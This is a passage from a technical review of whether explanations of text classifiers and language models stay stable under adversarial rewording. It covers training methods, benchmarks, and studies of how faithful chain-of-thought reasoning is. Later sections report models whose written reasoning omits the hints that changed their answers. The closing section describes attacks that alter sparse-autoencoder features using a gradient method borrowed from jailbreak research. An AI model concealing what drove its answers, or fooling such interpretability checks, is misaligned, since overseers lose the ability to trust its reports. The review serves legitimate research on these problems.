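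Two detectors also look for the words that an attacker has changed. *RTD-Guard* (2026) picks out suspicious words with a separate language model trained to spot replaced words, then masks them and checks whether the classifier's confidence shifts sharply. It doesn't need an explanation of the classifier. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses explanations and gives a mathematical guarantee that they will reveal at least some of the changed words. The guarantee applies to classifiers that combine predictions from many random subsets of a text, in this case 10,000 subsets that each leave out 80% of the words. It weakens as the attacker changes more words.

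None of this tests the vulnerability argument. Tuck and Verma trained and tested their detector only on attacks that had fooled the model. Their results show that a text with a flipped label is often in an unstable position, but a discrepancy is supposed to give a warning while the label is still correct. These detectors also don't check whether the credited words are relevant to the task, so they wouldn't distinguish a switch to "cinema" from a switch to "funny". No published study appears to have used explanation discrepancies to find reliance on irrelevant words and then confirmed that this reliance causes errors.

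### The missing test

A direct test would use one classifier and ask whether the texts with the largest discrepancies are also the easiest to attack:

1. Take texts that the model classifies correctly, and reword each with random synonym swaps that people judge to preserve the meaning.
2. Keep the pairs in which both versions get the correct label.
3. Measure the discrepancy in each pair, and sort the pairs by its size.
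4. Run a new prediction attack on the reworded texts, and compare how often it succeeds in the high-discrepancy and low-discrepancy groups.

The swaps in the first step should be random because a failed TextFooler attack has already pushed the text partway to a flipped label.

The two groups also have to be equal in confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) studied a related signal in image classifiers, namely whether a prediction survives a mild change to the image. On clean images, survival depended mostly on the gap between the model's scores for its top two labels, and the signal added almost nothing to ordinary confidence. It did add information on noisy or attacked images, where the model was overconfident. Explanation discrepancies could follow the same pattern. If they only pick out texts on which the model has low confidence,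 the confidence score can provide the warning with much less computation.

A strong attack would hide any difference between the two groups because nearly every prediction would flip. TextFooler, for example, flips 97% of DeBERTa's correct predictions on IMDB. The test should therefore limit the number of swaps, or compare how many swaps each text needs before its label flips. About 400 pairs in each group would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 50%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

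A second version would test step 3 more closely. If "clever" loses its importance when "smart" replaces it, the test would put "smart" into other reviews where "clever" is the main evidence and count the errors. If step 3 holds, synonyms with large discrepancies should cause more errors than those with small ones. If the discrepancies come from redundant evidence, attacks on the original pairs should succeed no more often in the high-discrepancy group, and perhaps less often. If they come from the explanation method, neither version should show a difference, and repeating the test with a second explanation method would help confirm this.

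Nobody appears to have published either version for text classifiers. The closest study, *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026), tested whether explanations shift before a model's stated error rate stops being reliable. It used networks that change over time, such as records of who pays whom. When the researchers introduced gradual changes into real transaction data, the explanations gave a warning in all 15 runs, a median of 27 time steps before the error rate became unreliable, with no false alarms in 15 runs without such changes. However, the main warning signal missed one kind of change that made the model unreliable, and no signal that worked without correct labels gave advance warning when a real market shut down abruptly.

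## Can training keep both the prediction and its reasons stable?

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't aim at stable reasons, because its loss rewards only the correct label. With $D$ for the original training texts and $D'$ for their attacked versions, it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x',y) \in D'}\big[L(f_\theta(x'), y)\big],$$

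where $L$ is small when the model gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. Neither term compares the reasons behind the two predictions. If models B and C give "positive" the same probability on both versions of a review, they have the same loss, although only model C relies on the same words both times.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, make this precise for images. They apply integrated gradients to the loss $\ell$ instead of the model's score, and they follow the path from the original image $x$ to an attacked image $x'$. Each pixel's score is then its contribution to the change in the loss, and the scores add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$. It follows that

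$$\max_{x'} \ell(x') = \ell(x) + \max_{x'} \sum_i IG_i(x, x').$$

For images, adversarial training minimises the left-hand side by training on the worst nearby image it can find. It therefore controls the sum of the scores but not their individual sizes. If an attack raises the loss by 1.0 through one input and lowers it by 1.0 through another, the scores sum to zero and training does not reduce either one. For single-layer networks, however, Chen and colleagues prove that training against the worst attack on the prediction also limits the total size of the scores.

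### How FLAT works

Chen and Ji designed feature-level adversarial training (FLAT) to make a text classifier treat a word and its substitute as equally important. It has five steps:

1. Learn an importance score $\phi_w$ between 0 and 1 for every word $w$ in the vocabulary. A small network computes the score from the word's embedding alone, so a word has the same score in every text.
2. Draw a random mask for each word of a training text. The mask is 1 with probability $\phi_w$ and 0 otherwise, and a 0 hides the word by turning its embedding into zeros. The classifier has to predict the label from the remaining words.
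3. Reward uncertain masks with an entropy term, which pulls every score towards 0.5 unless the prediction depends on that word.
4. Penalise the difference between the score of each replaced word and the score of its substitute.
5. Attack the updated model and train again, for the same three to five cycles as in ordinary adversarial training.

After training, the model no longer draws masks. It multiplies each embedding by the word's importance score instead. The full loss is

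$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D \cup D'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_W\, L\big(f_\theta(W \odot x), y\big) - \beta\, H(W \mid x)\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\sum_{i:\, x_i \neq x'_i} |\phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i}|\Big],$$

where $W \odot x$ is the text after masking, $H$ is the entropy of the masks, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two extra terms. A single word contributes $-\phi \ln \phi - (1-\phi)\ln(1-\phi)$ to the entropy. This is 0 when the score is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.69, when the score is 0.5. Without the entropy term, the model could simply keep every word, and the scores would say nothing about importance.

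In Chen and Ji's illustration, an attack replaces "fantastic" with "marvelous". The model masks out "marvelous", relies on the neutral word "movie" and predicts the wrong label. If "fantastic" has a score of 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.3, the difference is 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the value for the LSTM on SST-2, the penalty adds 0.0006 to the loss. Raising the score for "marvelous" to 0.85 would shrink the difference to 0.05, but lowering the score for "fantastic" to 0.3 would remove it entirely. The prediction loss favours high scores, because a score of 0.3 masks "marvelous" in 70% of the draws, which makes the right label hard to predict.

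Equal importance scores don't guarantee equal contributions to the prediction. In a model that adds up its words' contributions, each word contributes its importance score $\phi$ times the weight that the rest of the model gives to its embedding. If "fantastic" and "marvelous" both had a score of 0.9 but had weights of 2.0 and 0.5, they would contribute 1.8 and 0.45. The score also has no sign, so "good" and "bad" can both have scores close to 1. The model has to learn from the labelled texts what each word indicates about the label.

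### How much FLAT improved

Chen and Ji compared FLAT with ordinary adversarial training in 32 settings, covering four networks, four datasets and two attacks. The table gives the results for TextFooler on SST-2, with ordinary adversarial training first and FLAT second. The last two columns are Kendall correlations between the explanations of the original and attacked texts.

| Network | After-attack accuracy | Integrated gradients | LIME |
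|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 12.36% → 17.76% | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| CNN | 2.53% → 37.07% | 0.52 → 0.70 | 0.35 → 0.39 |
| BERT | 5.60% → 12.41% | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.13 → 0.21 |
| DeBERTa | 7.96% → 11.59% | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.20 → 0.22 |

FLAT had higher after-attack accuracy and higher correlations for both explanation methods in all 32 comparisons. Its accuracy on unaltered texts was never more than two percentage points below that of a model with ordinary training. But the CNN's gain in the table is unusually large. The median gain over ordinary adversarial training was about 5 percentage points in after-attack accuracy and 0.06 in the correlation for integrated gradients.

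The CNN's results also vary strangely with the source of its training texts. Under a PWWS attack, it classified 14.83% of the SST-2 sentences correctly after FLAT training on texts from PWWS, but 42.56% after FLAT training on texts from TextFooler. TextFooler's texts are unlikely to be nearly three times as good a preparation for PWWS as PWWS's own, so much of the gap may come from the particular training run or its settings. Chen and Ji ran each setting only once and chose the settings by accuracy on the standard test sets. According to the published code, UVa-NLP's *FLAT*, the best values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ differ between models and datasets, and the suggested search range is 0.0001 to 1,000.

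The correlations between explanations again mix pairs that kept their label with pairs that didn't. FLAT leaves fewer flipped labels, which alone could raise the average correlation. If that were the main cause, the largest gains in accuracy should go with the largest gains in correlation. Across the 32 comparisons, the two gains correlate at about 0.46, but this falls to about −0.15 without two of the CNN results. FLAT therefore probably does more for explanations than prevent flips, though only separate figures for same-label pairs could confirm this.

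The method remained weak on transformers. TextFooler still flipped about 86% of BERT's correct predictions on SST-2. With LIME, the correlation for BERT and DeBERTa did not exceed 0.25 on any dataset, although LIME's own random variation may explain part of the low correlation.

Chen and Ji also tested the SST-2 models on six attacks not used in training. FLAT had the highest after-attack accuracy in all 24 combinations of network and attack, including those with the CNN, which ordinary adversarial training had made less accurate against four of the six attacks. Against one genetic attack, the CNN's accuracy was 55.02% with FLAT and 16.42% with ordinary adversarial training. But against Clare, which uses a language model to fill in blanked-out words, accuracy with FLAT was only 5.29% for BERT and 1.37% for DeBERTa.

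### Which parts of FLAT matter

To find out whether FLAT needs both extra terms, Chen and Ji removed them from the LSTM's training on SST-2:

| Version | Unaltered texts | After a TextFooler attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 84.79% | 17.76% |
| No importance penalty | 83.96% | 9.99% |
| No entropy term | 84.34% | 8.18% |
| Neither term | 84.40% | 8.35% |

Each term is useful only with the other. Without the importance penalty, FLAT did worse than ordinary adversarial training, which reached 12.36% on the same task. Without the entropy term, all the masks stayed close to 1, so the penalty had little to equalise.

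With all the masks close to 1 and no penalty, FLAT should be practically the same as ordinary adversarial training, but it scored four percentage points lower. The mask layer may have a side effect, or scores may vary this much between training runs. If they do, many of FLAT's smaller gains could be due to chance, although FLAT would be unlikely to come out ahead in all 32 comparisons by chance alone.

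The ablation covers only accuracy. Chen and Ji also tested 1,000 random words with ten synonyms of each, and found that the learned scores of synonyms varied more without the penalty. But they don't report how removing the penalty affected integrated gradients or LIME, so it isn't clear which part of FLAT makes the explanations steadier.

They also tried a simpler idea: sorting the vocabulary into groups of similar words and giving each group a single shared mask. A CNN trained this way on AG News classified less than 2% of the attacked texts correctly. However, this was not quite a fair test of the idea, because it used at most 50 groups for a vocabulary of 21,821 words. That is more than 400 words per group on average, and few of those can have been synonyms.

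### Penalising changes in the explanation

FLAT never computes an explanation during training. A more direct approach adds the change in the explanation to the loss. The main version in *Robust Attribution Regularization* minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x'} \sum_i |IG_i(x, x')|.$$

The absolute values prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling. A second version adds the same penalty to ordinary adversarial training. On photographs of flowers, Chen and colleagues attacked the explanations and counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed the same. The overlap was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with adversarial training, 65% with the main version and 66% with the second. Adversarial training alone therefore produced most of the improvement on these images, even though in theory it controls the scores only weakly. The penalty raised the overlap further on all four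 image datasets. The main version protected predictions less well, classifying 24% of attacked flower photographs correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training and 47% for the second version.

The penalty was also hard to reduce during training. On handwritten digits, the ordinary loss ended at about 1 while the penalty stayed between 10 and 20. A gradient-based explanation is itself a derivative, so training on it requires second derivatives, which Chen and colleagues found made deeper networks unstable.

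The explanation-only training of Boopathy and colleagues avoids some of this computation by using class activation maps, which show the image regions that support a label and are much easier to compute than integrated gradients. During training nobody knows which wrong label an attacker will choose, so the penalty on changed explanations covers all the wrong labels and weights each by the probability the classifier gives it on the attacked image.

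This worked especially well against attacks stronger than those in training. On handwritten digits, with pixel changes a third larger than the training had allowed, the model with adversarial training classified 0% of the images correctly. A version of the explanation-only method that trains on label-flipping attacks classified 38.5% correctly, and adding the adversarial loss raised this to 62%. However, accuracy on unaltered images was lower, particularly on a subset of the ImageNet photographs, where it was about 66%, compared with 79% for adversarial training. These tests again used only 200 images.

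Boopathy and colleagues also retested the main version of robust attribution regularization on digits. The trained network classified 0.5% of attacked images correctly, whereas the method's inventors had reported 81%. The benefit evidently depends heavily on the network, the attack and the training settings.

The amount of computation required is still a problem in more recent work. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that even measuring the robustness of explanations often requires second derivatives. It therefore compares training methods by robustness, accuracy, training time and restrictions on the network's design. It also examines whether the gains for gradient-based explanations carry over to attention.

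### The same idea for medical text

Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, brought the direct penalty to text. They adapted FAR, a training framework from image research, to word swaps. For an attacked version $s'$ of a text $s$, it minimises

$$(1-\delta)\, L\big(f(s'), y\big) + \delta\, d\big[A(s'), A(s)\big],$$

where $A$ is the explanation by integrated gradients, $d$ is the cosine distance between two explanations, and $\delta$ sets the balance between the label and the explanation. The attacks, called DARE, take substitutes from language models that suit the type of text, because general synonym lists lack many medical words.

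In one patient's review of the antidepressant Zoloft, the attack changed "didn't feel much better or happier" to "better or anything". RoBERTa with ordinary training still predicted the same label with full confidence, but the cosine similarity between its explanations before and after the attack was −0.32 (1 means the same pattern). The table gives the average similarity after attacks on drug reviews like this one, which the model sorts into five levels of satisfaction.

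| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Attention | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Adversarial training hardly changed the similarity for integrated gradients, while FAR nearly doubled it. Although FAR used only integrated gradients in training, it also made the other three methods more stable, especially DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a neutral input. Adversarial training helped more on abstracts of cancer research, where it raised the similarity for integrated gradients from 0.06 to 0.46, while FAR raised it to 0.65.

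FAR can make explanations much steadier without protecting predictions any better than adversarial training does. Under attack, accuracy on the drug reviews was 61% with ordinary training, 67% with adversarial training and 65% with FAR. On the cancer abstracts, FAR also lowered the F1 score for unaltered texts from 0.82 to 0.73. This score combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels that the model finds.

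The test was fairly weak. DARE changed at most 5% of the words and tried five substitutes for each, whereas TransformerExplanationAttack tries 15. FAR had also been trained on this attack or a similar one, and Ivankay and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might succeed. They report no result for FAR on a third dataset, hospital discharge summaries of about 2,500 words. FAR has to keep the computations of several passes through the network in memory, which they describe as a bottleneck.

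### Learning the reasons from people

Another approach is to teach the model which words people consider important. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes AT-BMC, a model that predicts a label and marks the passages that support it. It learns to mark them from passages that people selected, such as "so close to being the perfect movie". Li and colleagues trained the model adversarially by changing names, places and numbers outside those passages and by adding small shifts to the embeddings.

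On film reviews, the overlap (F1) between the passages marked by the model and those marked by humans was 50.6 with this adversarial training and 47.7 without it. Li and colleagues conclude that robust models give better reasons. However, they chose to test whether the label survives an attack, not whether the marked passages stay the same. The model's design doesn't guarantee that a stable label comes with stable reasons. The classifier reads the whole text, and the part that marks passages then receives the predicted label as an input, so the passages can stay the same while the classifier relies on other words. This happens in the paper's opening example, where a BERT classifier switched from positive to negative after a few names and a number were changed, but the associated passages stayed the same.

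The attack results also need careful reading, because they imply an unusually low starting accuracy. On 100 reviews, AT-BMC's accuracy after a TextFooler attack was 22%, compared with 1% for ordinary BERT. The reported success rate of the attack on AT-BMC was 57.69%, which implies that the model had labelled only 52 of the 100 reviews correctly before the attack. The PWWS attack, with 38% accuracy afterwards and a 26.92% success rate, implies the same number. Yet the model's reported accuracy on the full test set is 94%. If it had labelled 94 of the 100 reviews correctly, the success rates would have been about 77% for TextFooler and 60% for PWWS, and the paper's headline reduction in attack success rate would fall from up to 69 percentage points to less than 40.

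### What a guarantee covers

All these methods are judged by particular attacks, and a better attack may undo their results. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. Their method changes the explanation and leaves the model as it is. It looks for the smallest set of words $E$ such that

$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{B}_E(x),$$

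where $M$ is the model's label and $\mathcal{B}_E(x)$ contains every version of the text in which the words in $E$ stay fixed and the embeddings of the others move within set limits. The limits can be a fixed distance or a box around each word's nearest neighbours. A verification program either proves that a candidate set works or returns a counterexample, which helps to choose the next candidate.

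The method guarantees that the label won't change if someone rewords only the words outside $E$ and stays within the limits. But the reworded text may have a different smallest set, and even a single text can have several. The method therefore doesn't rule out an explanation discrepancy, although each explanation is enough to fix the label.

It can also detect reliance on the wrong words. If we forbid the explanation from including certain words, such as a director's name, and no valid set of words is left, the decision depends on the forbidden words. For model B, forbidding "cinema" would be a stricter test than comparing two lists of scores.

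The limits are useful only if they are narrow. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation was already the entire review at a distance of 0.1. La Malfa and colleagues tested texts of up to 100 words on fully connected and convolutional networks, which are much simpler than BERT.

### Steadier explanations, judged by eye

In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, Sajad U P (2025) trained DistilBERT with small shifts to the embeddings and random typing errors. This protected the predictions. With 20% of the characters altered, accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training. Sajad U P also concludes that the explanations became substantially more stable, based on looking at one email and two altered versions of it, but says that the study computed no formal measure of stability.

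The paper lists the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) in each case, so readers can count how many of the original ten remained. A misspelt word counts as a new token.

| Explanation method | Ordinary training, two altered emails | Robust training, two altered emails |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 and 6 | 5 and 7 |
| SHAP | 5 and 3 | 5 and 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 |

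The two models differ clearly only with integrated gradients. They tie with LIME and differ by a single token with SHAP. The alterations removed "security" from one email and "unauthorized" from the other. Both words are sensible reasons to suspect phishing, so some change in the explanations was appropriate.

### Can training produce stability for show?

Training that penalises changes in word scores may keep the scores steady without making the model's reasoning any steadier. In principle, a network could satisfy a penalty on its gradients partly through its behaviour at points between word embeddings, where no real text lies.

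The scores remain true of the trained model, which is one reply to the suspicion that training has merely smoothed the explanation. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) notes that such training changes the model and not the explanation method, so integrated gradients keep all their mathematical properties. Chen and colleagues likewise call attributions "facts about model behaviors", though they add that a robust attribution isn't necessarily a correct one. Nor does the reply show that the model's reasons are good, since a classifier that relied on "cinema" in both versions of a review would have accurate scores and perfectly stable explanations.

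A better check uses an explanation method that had no part in the training. FAR partly passes this test, but three of its four explanation methods use gradients or something close to them, so they could share the same artefact. FLAT's result is more convincing here because its loss contains neither integrated gradients nor LIME, yet both became steadier. LIME doesn't use gradients, so reshaping gradients between words wouldn't be enough to steady it. FLAT's importance scores are also part of the computation, since the model multiplies each embedding by its score.

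Better predictions under new attacks are further evidence that training has really changed the model. For FLAT, this evidence comes from six attacks. FAR's predictions were no harder to attack than those of adversarial training, so there is less evidence that its steadier explanations reflect a real change. The most direct test would be to delete the credited words from the original and reworded texts and check whether the label depends on them in both, but neither paper reports this test. Ivankay and colleagues say they assume, and did not verify, that the explanations reflect the model's behaviour.

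Training can also make reasons too stable. Many of the word swaps in these attacks change the meaning, but the training treats them all as equivalent. When an attack changes "treat" to "cure", FLAT pushes the two words towards the same importance in every text. In the Zoloft review, the attack on the FAR model changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", and the similarity of 0.79 between the explanations counts as a success. These are different side effects, and a good classifier of drug reviews might rightly weight them differently. Chen and Ji expect higher-quality attacked texts to improve accuracy further, but neither they nor Ivankay and colleagues report asking people to check the swaps used in training.

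## Do large language models keep their answers but change their explanations?

The evidence so far comes mostly from classifiers that choose one label from a short list. A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, and researchers explain that answer in three main ways. "The same answer for different reasons" means something different for each:

| Explanation | What it consists of | Same answer, different reasons |
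|---|---|---|
| Word scores | Scores that a method computes for the words or passages of the prompt | The credit moves to other parts of the prompt |
| Written explanations | Reasons or reasoning steps that the model writes | The text gives different grounds for the answer |
| Internal features | Patterns that researchers read from the numbers inside the model | Different patterns are active |

A model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so many studies use multiple-choice questions or single-token answers. Each output token also has its own set of word scores, so a 50-token answer has 50 explanations.

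Scores that a model writes down on request are written explanations in numerical form, not word scores in this sense. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked three models to explain how they matched database records, and none of them ran a formal explanation algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B described a different procedure from one record to the next, including word similarity, a variant of LIME or SHAP, and assigning zero to everything.

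### Word scores on the prompt

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one irrelevant token to the end of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets were the same size, about 77%, 62% and 61% of the important tokens remained. But the comparison wasn't limited to prompts whose answers stayed the same, and all three models are old.

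*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared token scores for sentences in the active voice with those for passive versions. Its method combines attention, the effect of masking a token, and second derivatives (the Hessian). On Phi-3 Medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, the method's token rankings agreed better across the two versions than those of older methods. This test, too, didn't require the model's output to stay the same.

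They also varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next token. For Llama 3.1 70B, three measures of explanation quality changed by less than 1% with HETA and by 2.1% to 3.4% with the other methods. But two quite different explanations can be equally good by such measures, so this doesn't show that the explanations themselves stayed the same.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of a prompt and compared explanations only if the model's output was unchanged. The explanations scored whole blocks of the prompt, such as a retrieved passage, instead of single words. The table gives the results for 20 reading-comprehension examples. The last column measures how credit splits between duplicates, and lower is better.

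| Method | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap | Split between duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Deleting blocks | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE, the paper's own method | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The paper describes RISE as significantly more stable than methods that delete blocks, but its rankings were the least stable of the three. Its definition helps to explain why. The score of a block $C_i$ is proportional to

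$$I\big(C_i;\, T \mid C_{\setminus i}\big),$$

the information that the block gives about the next token $T$ when all the other blocks are known. If a fact appears twice, neither copy adds anything to the other, so both get a score of zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove this, yet they also state that adding a redundant block leaves the scores of the original blocks unchanged. Both can't be true, because copying the most important block would reduce its score to zero. They defend the low correlation as intentional, since RISE is meant to take credit away from repeated material.

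They also argue that any change in the scores must be instability in the explanation, because the output is the same. As with small classifiers, this doesn't follow, because a model may read the answer from one copy of a repeated passage in the original prompt and from the other copy after a reordering. The experiment mainly used GPT-2, a model from 2019. Its prompts had few blocks (five in the paper's example), which makes a high top-5 overlap easy to reach. The experiment still confirms that apparent stability depends heavily on the explanation method.

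Paraphrasing can also mislead methods that look for the cause of a bad answer. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) traces unsafe replies to the turns of a conversation that led to them. It also tests this tracing on paraphrased user turns, keeping the model's replies word for word. Agreement with the correct turns (F1) fell from 61.9 to 46.9, while agreement on the exact passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. The replies stayed the same only because the test fixed them, and the model might have replied differently to the paraphrased turns.

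Researchers are still comparing word scores under paraphrase in small classifiers. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), paraphrasing lowered a stability score by 9% to 23% in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and data split. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the same models used in the attacks of 2021 to 2023.

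### Written reasons vary by chance

A language model can justify an answer after giving it, or write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Reasoning models are language models whose training rewards them for working through a problem at length before they answer.

In both cases the model normally picks each token at random according to its computed probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give the same answer with different reasons, a form of baseline instability. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that this complicates Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption linking identical predictions to identical reasoning.

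Greedy decoding removes the random draws by always picking the most probable token. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses it to isolate the effect of paraphrasing on answers, though not on reasons, and measures the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer. But greedy decoding can exaggerate small differences. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight rewording can change which one is picked, and the rest of the explanation can change with it.

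Different words can also express the same reasoning. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which five responses to a problem with six minus signs in front of a number all reached the correct answer. One added "verified" after each step, another used the rule that an even number of minus signs cancels out, and a third worked from the simpler case of −(−(−3)). The arithmetic was equivalent, but a measure of word overlap would count these as different explanations.

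A fair test would ask whether rewording a question changes the reasons more than a second run does. For a question $q$ and a rewording $q'$, one could collect several responses to each, keep those with the same answer, and calculate

$$\Delta = \bar d(q, q') - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\bar d(q, q) + \bar d(q', q')\big],$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference in meaning between the reasons in two different responses. If reasons differ by 0.30 between runs on the same wording and by 0.32 between wordings, the rewording accounts for only 0.02. No published study appears to have done this, although several come close.

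*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) examines whether a model's explanation changes by comparing the reasoning in three responses to the same question. It builds on an earlier finding that stable reasoning and consistent answers don't necessarily occur together.

*What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) keeps the question the same but gives a model a faithful, missing or corrupted rationale. It records the final answer and a judgment of whether the answer has support. The table shows how often the answer and the judgment each stayed the same across all five versions of the rationale.

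| Questions | Same answer | Same judgment of support |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 85.5% | 40.5% |
| HotpotQA | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| 2Wiki | 67.0% | 31.0% |

When rationales were corrupted, 65% to 97% of the changes in judgment occurred without a change in the answer. Recording only the answers would therefore miss most of these changes. But a corrupted rationale should change a judgment of support, so these figures don't show that the judgments are unreliable.

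### How large a change should matter?

A test of written explanations also has to separate harmless rewordings from changes that ought to alter the answer. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) grade changes from 0 (the reasoning is unaffected) to 3 (the evidence clearly points to another option). A model should keep its answer after a weak change, which they call robust self-consistency, and give a different one after a strong change, which they call responsive self-consistency.

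Most changes to the reasoning steps in an existing set of test questions were weak. More than half were graded 0 or 1, and for most of the models that wrote the steps, fewer than 10% of the changes were graded 3. An earlier study assumed that every change should alter the answer, so it may have marked models down for correctly ignoring harmless edits.

Distance between sentence vectors was no help in grading the changes. Its correlation with human grades was −0.10 across 96 reworded questions, compared with 0.89 for a language model given the question, the reasoning and the grading rules. The human grades measure whether a change should affect the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether it preserves the meaning, but the weak correlation is another reason to distrust the sentence-vector checks in attacks on small classifiers.

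Le and colleagues also found that models often changed their answers after weak changes to the question. A study of written reasons that kept only the pairs with the same answer would exclude these failures, so it should report how many pairs it dropped, as should a study that uses $r$ or $k$.

### Steady reasons and a different answer

Written reasons can also stay similar when the model's answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined questions that a model answered in opposite ways under two versions of the prompt. After the researchers removed statements about which source the model relied on, the two chains of thought were still 96% as similar to each other as those from pairs with the same answer.

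In one example, Claude partly accepted a misleading claim in one version and rejected it in the other, but both times it listed the same three facts, about a Japanese astronomer, a comet and a guitar teacher. For every model except GPT-4o, a reader who compared only the reasoning would have had little sign that the answers were opposite. GPT-4o's reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed.

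A model can also give a wrong answer after correct reasoning in the same response. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured models to abandon correct answers. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning was still correct in 50% to 55% of cases on three sets of questions. The figure was 32% on school mathematics problems, perhaps because the answer is the last step of the calculation.

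*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning. For instance, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer "yes" again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. This resembles an explanation discrepancy, except that the questions differ in meaning and at least one answer must be wrong. The pattern suggests that something other than the stated argument determined the answer.

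### How far written reasons can be trusted

The usual way to test faithfulness is to add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint at one of the options. If the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. In the other 41% of R1's cases, a reader would not learn from the explanation what had changed the answer.

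How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model could therefore pass one faithfulness test and fail another. These figures are for models from early 2025 or before and may not apply to current ones.

An explanation can omit a cause and still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's other answers. The explanations helped, and in all five model families they helped more than a different model's explanation of the same answer.

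In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but for different reasons. Swapping in Sonnet's explanation would have reversed the observer's prediction about another case. This is good evidence that different explanations can reflect differences in how two models behave, even when their answers agree. However, it doesn't show that the same holds when a single model changes its explanation after its input is reworded.

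Model size and prompting also affect how faithful explanations are. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by editing the text so that the decision would change. Larger models' edits more often changed their own decisions. One style of prompt produced smaller edits that agreed better with human explanations but were less faithful. Consistent, convincing reasons may therefore reflect the prompt rather than the model's decision process.

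### Changing one token to change the features

A third approach derives explanations from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to represent these activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and to rebuild them from those features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as harmful requests. They can then use the active features to explain what the model has detected in a prompt.

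Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether small changes to a prompt can alter this list. The paper's earlier title was *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*. The attacks had four goals:

| | All active features | One chosen feature |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Make the list as different as possible from the original | Turn a feature on or off |
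| Targeted | Make the list resemble that of an unrelated text | Give a feature the on or off state it has in the unrelated text |

Each attack could replace one token or add one at the end. Li and colleagues tried every position in the text and averaged the results, so an attack at the best position could be more effective than the average they report. The search adapts a gradient method that others had developed to make language models produce harmful text, and it needs access to the model's internals.

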